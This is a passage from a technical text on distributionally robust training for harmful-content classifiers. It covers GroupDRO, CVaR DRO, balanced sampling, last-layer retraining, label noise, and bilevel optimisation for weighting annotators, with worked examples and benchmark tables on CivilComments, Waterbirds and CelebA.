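Suppose the classifier meets a new mix of the training groups, with shares $q_g$ that add up to one. Its average loss is then

$$\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta) \;\le\; \max_k L_k(\theta)\,\sum_g q_g \;=\; \max_k L_k(\theta)$$

because replacing every group's loss with the largest one can only raise the sum. No mix of the groups can do worse than the worst group, and a mix made up entirely of that group does exactly as badly. Minimising the largest group loss is therefore the same as preparing for the worst possible subpopulation shift.

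GroupDRO protects against the worst mix of groups, but its average loss is higher than ERM's on milder mixes. For example, ERM might reach losses of 0.2 and 1.0 on two groups while GroupDRO reaches 0.5 on both. If the second group makes up 10% of the traffic, ERM's average loss is 0.28 and GroupDRO's is 0.5. GroupDRO has the lower average loss only when the second group exceeds 37.5% of the traffic. A platform that expects a stable mix and considers every mistake equally bad has little reason to accept a higher average loss for this protection.

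The bound also applies to loss, not accuracy. With two classes, hard labels and a threshold of 0.5, every mistake has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so a group's error rate can't exceed its average loss divided by 0.69. A worst-group loss of 0.2 allows up to 29% errors, and a loss of 0.5 allows up to 72%. Lower group losses don't always mean better decisions. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), which assigns codes and sub-codes to text, standard group-robust training reduced the average group loss compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, fell by 2.1 points for codes and 1.4 for sub-codes.

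The inequality also does not cover a known group whose texts have changed, or a harm outside every group. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a variant that relaxes the first restriction. The variant assumes that the developer has plenty of unlabelled text from the platform where the classifier will run, which suits moderation because unlabelled comments are abundant. It takes the distribution of texts from this data and considers only mixtures of the training sources' labelling patterns, $p(y \mid x)$. It still assumes that the correct labels on the new platform follow some such mixture, and the paper's theory concerns linear classifiers.

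### Why large networks defeat it

Everything so far concerns the true loss on each group, averaged over all the text the group could contain. During training, we can measure only the loss on the training examples. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap, which GroupDRO does not directly control.

Large neural networks often have enough parameters to fit every training example. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, including the worst. The group weights have almost no effect at that point, because a gradient close to zero stays close to zero whether it is multiplied by 0.69 or 0.31. A network trained this far with ERM is already close to optimal for GroupDRO, even if it fits the rare group by memorising its few examples.

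Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this on three datasets. Waterbirds shows birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs in which words such as "not" and "never" can be clues to contradiction. In its smallest group, with 1,521 pairs, the second sentence contains a negation but follows from the first.

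With standard settings, both methods classified at least 99% of the worst group's training examples correctly but did far worse on new examples from those groups. To restrain the networks, the researchers increased the $\ell_2$ penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared size of the parameters to the loss. They raised that multiple from 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. Separately, they tried stopping training early, after one pass through the images or after three passes, instead of 20, through the sentence pairs.

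| Worst-group test accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, GroupDRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, GroupDRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong $\ell_2$ penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |
| Best settings for each method | 63.7 | 91.4 | 47.8 | 88.9 | 66.4 | 77.7 |

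A restrained network can't fit every training example. Under the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM fitted the rare group poorly, with a worst-group accuracy of 35.7% even on the training images, while GroupDRO reached 97.5%. Restraint lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on both image datasets. The last row is the fairest comparison because each method used its best settings, and GroupDRO still leads by 11 to 41 points. GroupDRO was already 17 points ahead on Waterbirds under standard settings, although the paper describes the two methods as performing similarly under those settings.

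For text classifiers, the practical advice is to limit the number of passes over the training data. When the language model BERT was trained on MultiNLI, stopping after three passes helped, but a stronger $\ell_2$ penalty didn't. Three passes is already a common choice for BERT.

### Correcting for small groups

Even a restrained network generalises less well from 56 examples than from thousands. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, GroupDRO's accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test images in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an allowance for this gap to each group's loss:

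$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ \hat L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

Here $\hat L_g$ is the loss on group $g$'s training examples, $n_g$ is the number of those examples, and $C$ is a constant that the developer chooses using held-out data. With $C = 2$, the best value on Waterbirds, the allowance is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training therefore keeps reducing the smaller group's training loss until it is about 0.23 below the larger group's.

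The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. With $C = 4$, the method overcompensated and performance on the large groups began to decline. The allowance is a rule of thumb based only on group size, so a small group with varied examples gets the same allowance as an equally small group with repetitive ones.

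### Results on toxic comments

The usual test of GroupDRO on harmful text is CivilComments, the WILDS dataset of news comments. ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 56.0% on it. The training set has 269,038 comments, about 11% of them toxic. There are 16 test groups, one toxic and one non-toxic for each of eight identities.

Later studies report a worst-group accuracy of 69% to 70% for GroupDRO. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) finds that GroupDRO raises worst-group accuracy from ERM's 58.6% to 69.0% but lowers average accuracy from 92.1% to 89.9%. That 2.2-point drop in average accuracy amounts to roughly 2,900 additional mistakes on the 133,782 test comments.

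The guarantee doesn't strictly apply to this score, because developers often train on coarser groups than the 16 in the test. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) uses four groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity. Toxic comments that mention Muslims are only part of one of these groups, not a mixture of the four, so their loss can be higher than any of the four group losses.

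Finer groups would close this gap in principle. Koh and colleagues tried 512 groups, one for every combination of label and identities, and got about the same result as with fewer groups. Many of those combinations must be rare, and a guarantee about a group's true loss is of little use when the group has only a few examples. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) instead made the test groups finer by adding groups defined by pairs of identities, such as toxic comments that mention both men and Christians. Every method's worst-group accuracy, including GroupDRO's, fell on these 72 groups.

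### Balanced sampling does about as well

A much simpler way to help small groups is to draw equally from every group during training. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tested two versions. Reweighting draws from the small groups more often, so that each of the four CivilComments groups makes up a quarter of each training batch on average. Subsampling discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest, which on CivilComments leaves 50,924 comments, 19% of the data. They tried 50 random settings for every method and repeated each run five times.

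| Method | Group labels in training | Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 61.3% |
| Sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally | No | 67.5% |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 69.9% |
| Subsampling to equal groups | Yes | 71.8% |
| Sampling groups equally | Yes | 72.0% |

The differences among the three methods that use group labels aren't statistically significant. Subsampling was about seven times faster than GroupDRO, averaged over four datasets, and was much less sensitive to regularisation. Without early stopping and strong penalties, GroupDRO lost 10.3 points on average, compared with 1.5 for subsampling.

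The second row of the table shows that balancing toxic against non-toxic comments, with no information about identities, achieves most of GroupDRO's gain over ERM. Jo and colleagues point out that non-toxic comments far outnumber toxic ones for every identity, so the main imbalance in this test is between classes. A classifier may therefore score higher on CivilComments because it catches more toxic comments in general, not because it has stopped treating the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity.

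GroupDRO has an advantage in principle over balanced sampling, which fixes the weights in advance even though two groups of equal size can differ in difficulty. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed set of weights gives the same classifier as GroupDRO, but finding it is as hard as running GroupDRO. For neural network losses, such weights may not exist. The paper gives an example where GroupDRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting ends at 1.0.

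On MultiNLI, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues measured 78.0% for GroupDRO and 69.6% for equal sampling. Their explanation is that few sentences contain a negation, so the shortcut helps on only a small part of the data, and strict balancing loses too much in removing it. If they are right, a developer should first check how much of the data a shortcut covers. Balancing might be enough for the phrase "I cannot", which appears in most non-toxic responses in Cheng and colleagues' dataset, but a rare trigger word looks more like the negations in MultiNLI, where GroupDRO did better.

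### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, 2022) starts from the idea that ERM learns useful features along with the shortcut but gives the shortcut too much weight. Deep feature reweighting trains a network with ERM, then freezes everything except the last layer, which turns the features into class scores. It refits that layer on a small dataset in which the shortcut doesn't hold, usually one with equal numbers of examples from each group. Refitting one layer takes little enough compute to try on a classifier that is already in use.

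The source of the small dataset can make a large difference. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) refitted the last layer of the same Waterbirds networks on balanced data from two sources. Worst-group accuracy was 92.5% with held-out images and 73.8% with training images. On CelebA, whose smallest training group has 1,387 images compared with 56 on Waterbirds, the gap was under two points. Held-out data also did better in published results on CivilComments, where a last layer fitted on held-out comments reached 70.1% and one fitted on training comments reached 58.0%, no better than ERM. Memorisation may be part of the reason, since the features of examples that the network has already fitted are a poor guide to those of new examples.

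### The latest scores

The 2021 scores of about 70% to 72% remained close to the state of the art for years. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still observed that most group-robust methods seldom scored above the low 70s on CivilComments. In an October 2026 comparison by Jo and colleagues, LEIA, which corrects the classifier in the directions where its errors concentrate, has the best score at 72.9%. Jo and colleagues' own method scores 71.0%.

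Wang and colleagues reported the highest result, 78.7% for ProME, in August 2026. This is 6.5 points above the best earlier entry in their table. ProME divides the training examples into those that look typical of their class and those that don't, penalises differences in loss between the two sets, and then refits the last layer on balanced held-out data. The table copies the other methods' scores from their original papers, which used different settings, so it isn't a controlled comparison. Jo and colleagues' table doesn't include ProME. The source of the gain is also unclear. In a shortened CivilComments experiment, ProME and variants with a different split or no penalty scored within 0.34 points of one another after last-layer refitting, so neither the split nor the penalty seems to explain ProME's 8.6-point lead over ordinary last-layer retraining.

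Small differences in scores between papers mean little. ERM, which should be the easiest method to reproduce, scores 55.6%, 56.0%, 58.6%, 61.3% and 63.7% on CivilComments in five of these papers. That range is about as wide as the gap between ERM and GroupDRO within a single study.

### Choosing the groups

GroupDRO protects only the groups that someone has defined. To remove a shortcut, the groups must separate examples where the shortcut works from examples where it fails, so researchers usually define groups by combining the label with the suspected clue. In the earlier invented table of 1,000 chatbot responses, the classifier was right on 50% of toxic responses containing "I cannot". If the only groups were "toxic" and "non-toxic", the toxic group's accuracy would be 81% and the failure would be hard to see.

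Grouping texts by the identity they mention protects people whose identity the classifier may treat as a sign of toxicity. Grouping by topic or harm category prepares for a surge in one kind of harm, such as fraud. Harmless texts also need their own groups to limit false alarms, because a classifier could do well on a group of only harmful texts by flagging everything. Grouping by source, such as the platform a comment comes from, makes sense when wording or annotation habits vary between sources. The classifier does not need group labels once it is in use.

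GroupDRO can improve worst-group accuracy even when the training groups are imperfect. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment without using gender to define the groups. Instead, they combined hair colour with a related attribute, whether the person wore lipstick, and four irrelevant ones such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. However, lipstick is a very good proxy for gender in photographs of celebrities, and a developer who doesn't know the shortcut can't choose such a proxy.

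### When nobody knows the groups

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) DRO does without groups by weighting individual examples. It minimises the average loss over the worst share $\alpha$ of the $n$ training examples:

$$\min_\theta \max_w \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta), \qquad 0 \le w_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

With ten comments and $\alpha = 0.2$, the two comments with the largest losses get a weight of 0.5 each and the others get zero. If those losses are 2.0 and 1.6, the objective is 1.8, and no group of two or more of the ten comments can have a higher average loss. The CVaR DRO objective is therefore an upper bound on the average loss of every group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, even if nobody has identified that group.

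Plain CVaR DRO can make the classifier too cautious because it prepares for all sets of high-loss examples, most of which don't correspond to any group that could plausibly dominate future traffic. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* restricts the maximisation to groups that a simple rule can describe, and achieves significantly higher worst-group accuracy than plain CVaR DRO on CivilComments.

Just Train Twice trains a classifier briefly with ERM, then trains a second classifier on data in which the examples the first got wrong are repeated, from 4 to 100 times in Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' tests. A briefly trained classifier is expected to rely on shortcuts, so the examples it gets wrong should be those where the shortcuts fail. On CivilComments, the method reached 67.8%, well above ERM's 61.3% but about the same as the 67.5% from balancing toxic and non-toxic comments, which needs only one round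 of training.

Methods of this kind usually still need group labels to choose among training runs. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues selected settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, Just Train Twice lost 19.7 points on average over four datasets and GroupDRO lost 14.9. Group labels on a small validation set were more useful than group labels on the training data. But that set can't be too small. CivilComments has 45,180 validation comments, of which only 162 are toxic comments about the smallest religious groups, so accuracy measured on them is imprecise.

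More recent work has reduced this dependence. Wang and colleagues list XRM, which infers the groups without group labels and then applies GroupDRO to them. Its reported result on CivilComments is 72.2%.

### Mislabelled comments attract weight

A high loss can mean that an example is hard and informative or that its label is wrong. Suppose a classifier correctly gives a harmless comment a 99% probability of being harmless. The loss is 0.01 if the comment is labelled correctly and 4.6 if it is mislabelled. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the 10% of examples with the largest losses may be mostly mislabelled, and CVaR DRO would train almost entirely on mislabelled examples. Just Train Twice would select many of the same examples and repeat them in training.

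GroupDRO weights whole groups, but label noise can still affect it because groups usually depend on the label. CivilComments has about 238,500 non-toxic and 30,500 toxic training comments. If 10% of all labels flip at random, about 23,900 non-toxic comments are labelled toxic, along with about 27,500 that are toxic, so nearly half of the comments labelled toxic are non-toxic. If the developer forms the groups from these labels, the toxic groups have a high loss that the model can remove only by memorising the wrong labels, and GroupDRO keeps giving those groups more weight.

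Jo and colleagues measured the damage from wrong labels by flipping training labels at random. They compared GroupDRO with their own method, POTER, and with AFR, which retrains the last layer with extra weight on high-loss examples.

| Share of labels flipped | GroupDRO | AFR | POTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69.0% | 66.2% | 71.0% |
| 10% | 57.6% | 64.6% | 68.4% |
| 20% | 57.2% | 65.4% | 64.2% |
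| 30% | 50.1% | 63.3% | 63.1% |

With one label in ten flipped at random, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments falls slightly below the 58.6% that ERM reaches with the original labels. AFR also relies on losses, but its accuracy barely drops. Jo and colleagues attribute this to the combination of AFR's class balancing and its validation step, which favoured nearly equal weights once the labels were noisy. Random flips are harsher than real annotation errors in one respect, because annotators rarely label a plainly harmless comment as toxic.

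Honest disagreement among annotators can skew GroupDRO's weights in a similar way. The soft-label loss on a two-to-one split can't fall below 0.637, so GroupDRO would give more weight to a contested group than to a unanimous one even when the classifier predicts both perfectly. Measuring each group's loss as the KL divergence between the votes and the classifier's predictions would remove this floor.

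To reduce the effect of label noise, DORO, which Zhai and colleagues proposed in 2021, discards the small share of examples with the highest losses at each step and applies CVaR DRO or a similar method to the rest. In a batch of 100 comments, it might drop the five with the highest losses and train on the next twenty or so. This works if the mislabelled examples have the highest losses. But a rare kind of threat that the classifier confidently classifies as harmless has an equally high loss, so DORO would drop it too.

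Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue against building on CVaR because it favours extreme points. They treat corrupted training data and later distribution shift as separate problems. In their model, an adversary may inspect the training set and replace a share $\epsilon$ of it with anything. Their algorithm uses robust averages, which a few extreme points can't move far, and minimises the worst-case loss over all distributions within a set distance of the clean data. Its error is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so cutting the corrupted share from 4% to 1% halves the bound. This guarantee is stronger than DORO's, but it holds for linear models with convex losses and for a different set of shifts, not for GroupDRO on a neural network.

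POTER weights each training comment by how closely it resembles trusted validation comments with the same label, rather than by its loss. It compares them using features from a language model that hasn't yet been trained on the task. A harmless comment mislabelled "toxic" should look unlike the trusted toxic comments and so get little weight. On CivilComments this helps most when 10% of the labels are wrong, and beyond that POTER does no better than AFR. The weights depend on the validation set, which must have correct labels and contain examples of the groups that matter.

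## How does bilevel optimisation learn how much to trust each annotator?

A small set of trusted labels can also show which annotators to believe. If training on one annotator's labels makes the classifier better on the trusted examples, that annotator's labels should get more weight. Bilevel optimisation adjusts these weights continuously while the classifier trains. However, the weights are only as good as the trusted examples, and they can't reflect an annotator's skill at spotting a harm that those examples leave out.

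### One problem inside another

Suppose $M$ annotators label every text. Each annotator $j$ has a raw score $w_j$, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights $v_j$ that add up to one. The soft label for text $i$ is the weighted vote

$$p_i(w) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} v_j\, e_{ij}$$

where $e_{ij}$ puts a probability of 1 on the class that annotator $j$ chose. Equal weights give the plain vote shares.

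The inner problem is ordinary training on these soft labels:

$$\theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta; w), \qquad L(\theta; w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\, p_i(w)\big)$$

The outer problem looks for the scores that produce the best classifier, as measured by its average loss $R$ on a clean validation set, a small held-out set with trusted labels:

$$\min_w R\big(\theta^*(w)\big)$$

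The scores affect $R$ only through the trained classifier, so an exact test of one set of weights takes a full training run. Trying every combination in steps of 0.1 would take 66 runs for three annotators and 3,003 for six. A gradient avoids this search because it shows how to improve all the weights at once.

The weights can also vary from text to text, since an annotator may judge insults well but slang badly. Cheng and colleagues use a second language model to compute the weights from the text, so $w$ stands for that model's parameters. The outer problem can also tune other parts of training, and Shen and colleagues use it to learn how far GroupDRO's group weights may deviate from equal weights.

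If no annotator chose the correct label for a text, no choice of weights can produce it. Cheng and colleagues therefore assume that each text received the correct label from at least one annotator.

### The outer gradient

The usual shortcut replaces full training with a single trial step of size $\mu$:

$$\theta'(w) = \theta - \mu\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta; w)$$

A change in the weights changes the training gradient, which changes $\theta'$, which changes the clean loss. The chain rule multiplies these effects together:

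$$\nabla_w R\big(\theta'(w)\big) = \left(\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial w}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta R(\theta') = -\mu \left(\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta\,\partial w}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta R(\theta')$$

This is easier to interpret for one annotator at a time. If the weights are the same for every text, the training gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients $g_j$ that would come from training on annotator $j$'s labels alone. The effect of annotator $j$'s weight is then

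$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial v_j} = -\mu\; g_j \cdot \nabla_\theta R(\theta')$$

The dot product is positive when training on annotator $j$'s labels would also lower the clean loss. Because the weights must add up to one, an annotator's raw score rises only if their dot product is above the weighted average.

Training repeats three steps:

1. Trial step: compute $\theta'$ from a batch of training texts, keeping track of how it depends on $w$.
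2. Weight update: measure the loss of $\theta'$ on clean examples and move $w$ against the outer gradient.
3. Real step: discard $\theta'$, go back to $\theta$, and take a training step with the new weights.

### A worked example

Two annotators disagree about whether a comment is toxic. The weight on the "toxic" vote is $v = \sigma(w)$, where $\sigma(w) = 1/(1+e^{-w})$ is the sigmoid function. The classifier has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives "toxic" a probability of $q = \sigma(\theta)$. Both $w$ and $\theta$ start at 0, so $v$ and $q$ both start at 0.5. The inner step size is 1. A clean example has the same text and the trusted label "toxic".

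The training gradient is $q - v = 0$, so the trial step leaves the parameter at 0. A different weight would have moved the parameter, because $\theta'(w) = \sigma(w) - 0.5$. The slope of $\theta'(w)$ at $w = 0$ is $v(1-v) = 0.25$, and the slope of the clean loss with respect to $\theta'$ is $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$. The outer gradient is the product of these slopes, $-0.5 \times 0.25 = -0.125$.

With an outer step size of 4, $w$ rises to 0.5 and $v$ rises from 0.50 to 0.62. The training gradient for the real step is 0.50 − 0.62 = −0.12, so $\theta$ becomes 0.12 and the classifier's probability rises from 0.50 to about 0.53. A second round raises $v$ to 0.72 and the probability to 0.58. If the trusted label had been "not toxic", the first round would have lowered $v$ to 0.38 and the probability to 0.47.

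Further rounds would push $v$ towards 1, because a higher score always fits a hard clean label better. The soft label would then become hard, and the disagreement would disappear from training. If the clean label were a split of 0.67 to 0.33, $v$ would settle at 0.67. With many comments and imperfect annotators, the weights usually settle between the extremes, but they still measure how well each annotator predicts the trusted labels. Bilevel optimisation with hard clean labels therefore resembles the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates one true label, more than it resembles training on vote shares.

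### What one step leaves out

The trial step measures how the weights affect the classifier after one update, but the outer problem concerns the classifier at the end of training. In the example, a fully trained classifier would match the soft label exactly, so $\theta^*(w) = w$ and the slope is 1 instead of 0.25. The true outer gradient is −0.5, four times the one-step estimate.

Longer unrolling takes $T$ trial steps before it measures the clean loss, then differentiates through all of them. In the example, this gives −0.38 after five steps and −0.47 after ten. It needs a lot of memory because the computer has to store every intermediate version of the model. Checkpointing, which stores some versions and recomputes the rest, makes memory grow with $\sqrt{T}$ instead of $T$ (*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, 2024). For 10,000 steps, this means storing roughly 100 copies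 of the model instead of 10,000. Differentiating through only the last few steps may be enough. In *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018) found that this often performs about as well as using the exact gradient, with far less memory and half the computation time.

Implicit differentiation ignores the path that training took. It relies on the fact that the training gradient is zero at the inner solution, which gives

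$$\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial w} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta^2}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta\,\partial w}$$

In the example this is −(1/0.25) × (−0.25) = 1, which gives the exact outer gradient. *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2019) notes that memory use depends only on the number of model parameters and hyperparameters, not on the length of training. But the formula requires the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which has 10¹⁶ entries for a model with 100 million parameters. So practical methods approximate the product of this inverse and a vector. The formula is also exact only at the inner solution, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that developers rarely solve the inner problem exactly.

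Penalty methods need no second derivatives. They optimise the weights and the classifier together, and penalise the classifier for fitting the soft labels worse than the best possible model would:

$$\min_{w,\theta}\; R(\theta) + \lambda\Big[L(\theta; w) - \min_\phi L(\phi; w)\Big]$$

A larger $\lambda$ brings the answer closer to the original problem's solution, but usually makes the optimisation harder. Penalty methods suit very large models. *ScaleBiO* (2024) applied a first-order method to a language model with 32 billion parameters. For SOBA, an earlier method that uses second derivatives, it lists a model with 7 million parameters.

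| Method | Outer gradient in the example | Memory | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial step | −0.125 | Does not grow with training length | Two to three times ordinary training |
| Ten unrolled steps | −0.472 | Grows with the number of steps | Ten trial steps for each weight update |
| Implicit differentiation | −0.500 | Does not grow with training length | Near-complete inner training, inverse Hessian |
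| Penalty with λ = 9 | −0.452 | A second copy of the model | Training both copies, choosing λ |

All four methods give a gradient with the same direction in this example, so a larger outer step size would make up for the small one-step gradient. With many parameters, the one-step gradient can also point in the wrong direction, because it ignores that training learns some features more slowly than others. In a simple logistic regression, a phrase that appears in 1% of comments takes roughly a hundred times as many steps to learn as one that appears in all of them. The one-step gradient therefore underestimates the value of an annotator whose labels matter mainly for rare phrases.

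*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) found that a learning rate chosen to minimise the loss one step ahead performs poorly when gradients are noisy and features are learnt at different speeds, which is true of most neural network training. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) shortened training enough to differentiate through the whole run. This improved results substantially on small, simple datasets but made little difference on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Both papers tuned the optimiser's settings, so they are only indirect evidence about annotator weights.

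### From weighting examples to weighting annotators

The first learned weights applied to whole examples. A high loss can come from a rare class or a wrong label, and this ambiguity affects GroupDRO and CVaR too. In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) argued that the problem has no clear answer without a trusted sample of what the classifier should get right.

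The method starts each batch with every weight at zero and uses a one-step gradient to find which examples would lower the loss on clean data if given more weight. It gives those examples positive weights that add up to one and leaves the rest at zero. This takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, the collection of photographs behind CIFAR-10H, with 40% of the training labels wrong. In one experiment, the wrong labels were spread over all the classes, and the method had 1,000 clean images. In another, the wrong labels all named the same class, and the method had 100 clean images.

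| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Errors spread over all classes | Errors all in one class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.0% | 59.5% |
| Random example weights | 86.1% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary training, then fine-tuning on the clean images | 78.7% | 82.8% |
| Learned example weights | 86.9% | 86.7% |

Random weights, which use no clean data, did almost as well as learned ones when the errors were spread evenly. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights act as a strong regulariser, so a large gain over ordinary training doesn't prove that the method has learned which labels to trust. The experiment with errors in one class is better evidence, because random weights fell far behind. In that experiment, though, stopping ordinary training early and then fine-tuning on the clean images reached 85.2%, 1.5 points below the learned weights. The gap was 4.1 points on CIFAR-100.

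*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) replaced the separate weights with a small neural network that takes an example's loss and returns its weight. The researchers trained it with the same loop of trial step, weight update and real step. The network learned to give more weight to high-loss examples when classes were imbalanced and to low-loss examples when 40% of the labels were wrong, so nobody had to choose between the two rules in advance. But a rare threat and a mislabelled comment with the same loss still get the same weight. *CMW-Net* (2022) made the weight depend on the class as well as the loss.

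*Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Out-of-Distribution Learning* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced MAPLE, which uses a robust loss as the outer objective, such as the CVaR loss on the worst 20% of validation examples. MAPLE's validation set is drawn at random from the same data as the training set, so a shortcut that works in training also works in validation, and minimising the average validation loss would do little to remove it.

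Without group labels on the training images, MAPLE reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.7% on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for GroupDRO. Over 100 weight updates on CelebA, the share of the total weight on blond men rose from under 1% to about 20%. MAPLE backpropagates through only the last training step, but it trains a new classifier to convergence before each weight update, which would take a lot of compute for a large language model.

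Cheng and colleagues combine the three-step loop, which takes less compute, with GroupDRO's robust loss as the outer loss, and apply the weights to the annotators' votes on each comment. Unlike example weights, which change how much a comment counts in training, these annotator weights change its label.

### Overfitting the clean set

The clean set helps to choose the weights, so a low loss on it is no longer independent evidence that the classifier works. Zhou and colleagues bound the resulting error. If the outer problem chooses among $K$ possible weightings using $n$ validation examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the chosen weighting is worse than the best available one by at most

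$$M\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}}$$

plus any error from solving the outer problem imperfectly. Here $M/n$ is the most that replacing one validation example can change the outer loss. If the outer loss is an ordinary error rate, $M$ is 1.

This formula depends on the number of possible weightings but not on the size of the classifier. With ten possible scores for each of three annotators, there are 1,000 weightings, and the bound is 0.15 with 1,000 clean examples and 95% confidence. If the outer problem chooses whether to keep or drop each of 10,000 training examples, the bound is 3.7, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. A large network that computes separate weights for every text is closer to the second case. A worst-group outer loss weakens the bound further, since one example in a group of 20 can change that group's error rate by five percentage points.

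*On Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Optimization Problem* (2022) observed this kind of overfitting when learning 2,000 example weights from 1,000 validation images. The test loss rose with eight inner steps per weight update, and the risk of overfitting grew with the number of inner steps. Solving the inner problem more accurately can therefore make the final classifier worse, and the crude one-step gradient may happen to give some protection. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*, prove that regularising both the inner and outer problems reduces overfitting, and their experiments on noisy labels support this.

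A clean set can be very small when the task is simple. Ren and colleagues ran a version of the CIFAR-10 experiment in which every wrong label named the same class. With 15 clean images in total, accuracy fell by only about two points, and using more than 100 brought no improvement. A toxic-comment classifier would probably need more clean examples, because annotators make different mistakes on different topics.

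### Inheriting the clean set's blind spots

The outer gradient reflects only the losses on clean examples. An annotator might recognise coded drug slang that the others miss but label ordinary insults carelessly. If the clean set contains insults and no drug slang, her weight falls. The other annotators' "harmless" votes then dominate the labels for the slang, and the classifier learns to miss it. Plain vote shares would have counted her vote in full, so in this case learned weights make the classifier worse at detecting the slang.

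Weights that depend on the text can limit the damage if the weighting model learns to give the annotator less weight only on insults. But without clean examples of drug slang, the model has no direct evidence of which annotators label it reliably.

Guarantees for bilevel optimisation usually assume that the validation data match the test data. The experiments in *Fine-grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2026), for instance, make this assumption even though they allow the training data to differ from the test data. Zhou and colleagues point out that the assumption fails when the validation set comes from the training distribution, as Cheng and colleagues' does, but the test set doesn't. A robust outer loss can prepare the classifier for a new mix of the groups in the validation set, but it can't represent a harm that the validation set doesn't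 contain.

### When weights stop mattering

GroupDRO's weights have little effect once a network fits all its training examples. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that example weights in general fade in the same way as training goes on. The reason lies in the shape of the cross-entropy loss. Let $u$ be an example's margin, the amount by which the score of the correct class exceeds that of the other. When $u$ is large, the loss is about $e^{-u}$, and multiplying it by a weight $a$ gives

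$$a\,e^{-u} = e^{-(u - \ln a)}$$

A weight of 4 is therefore equivalent to lowering the margin by $\ln 4$, or about 1.4. This matters when the margin is 2 but hardly at all when it is 100, and margins keep growing throughout training. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a theory of this effect that also covers learned weights. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) notes that the earlier findings all concern losses that, like this one, shrink exponentially. Byrd and Lipton restored part of the weights' influence with an $\ell_2$ penalty, but they object that nobody can tell how strong the penalty must be to produce the intended weighting.

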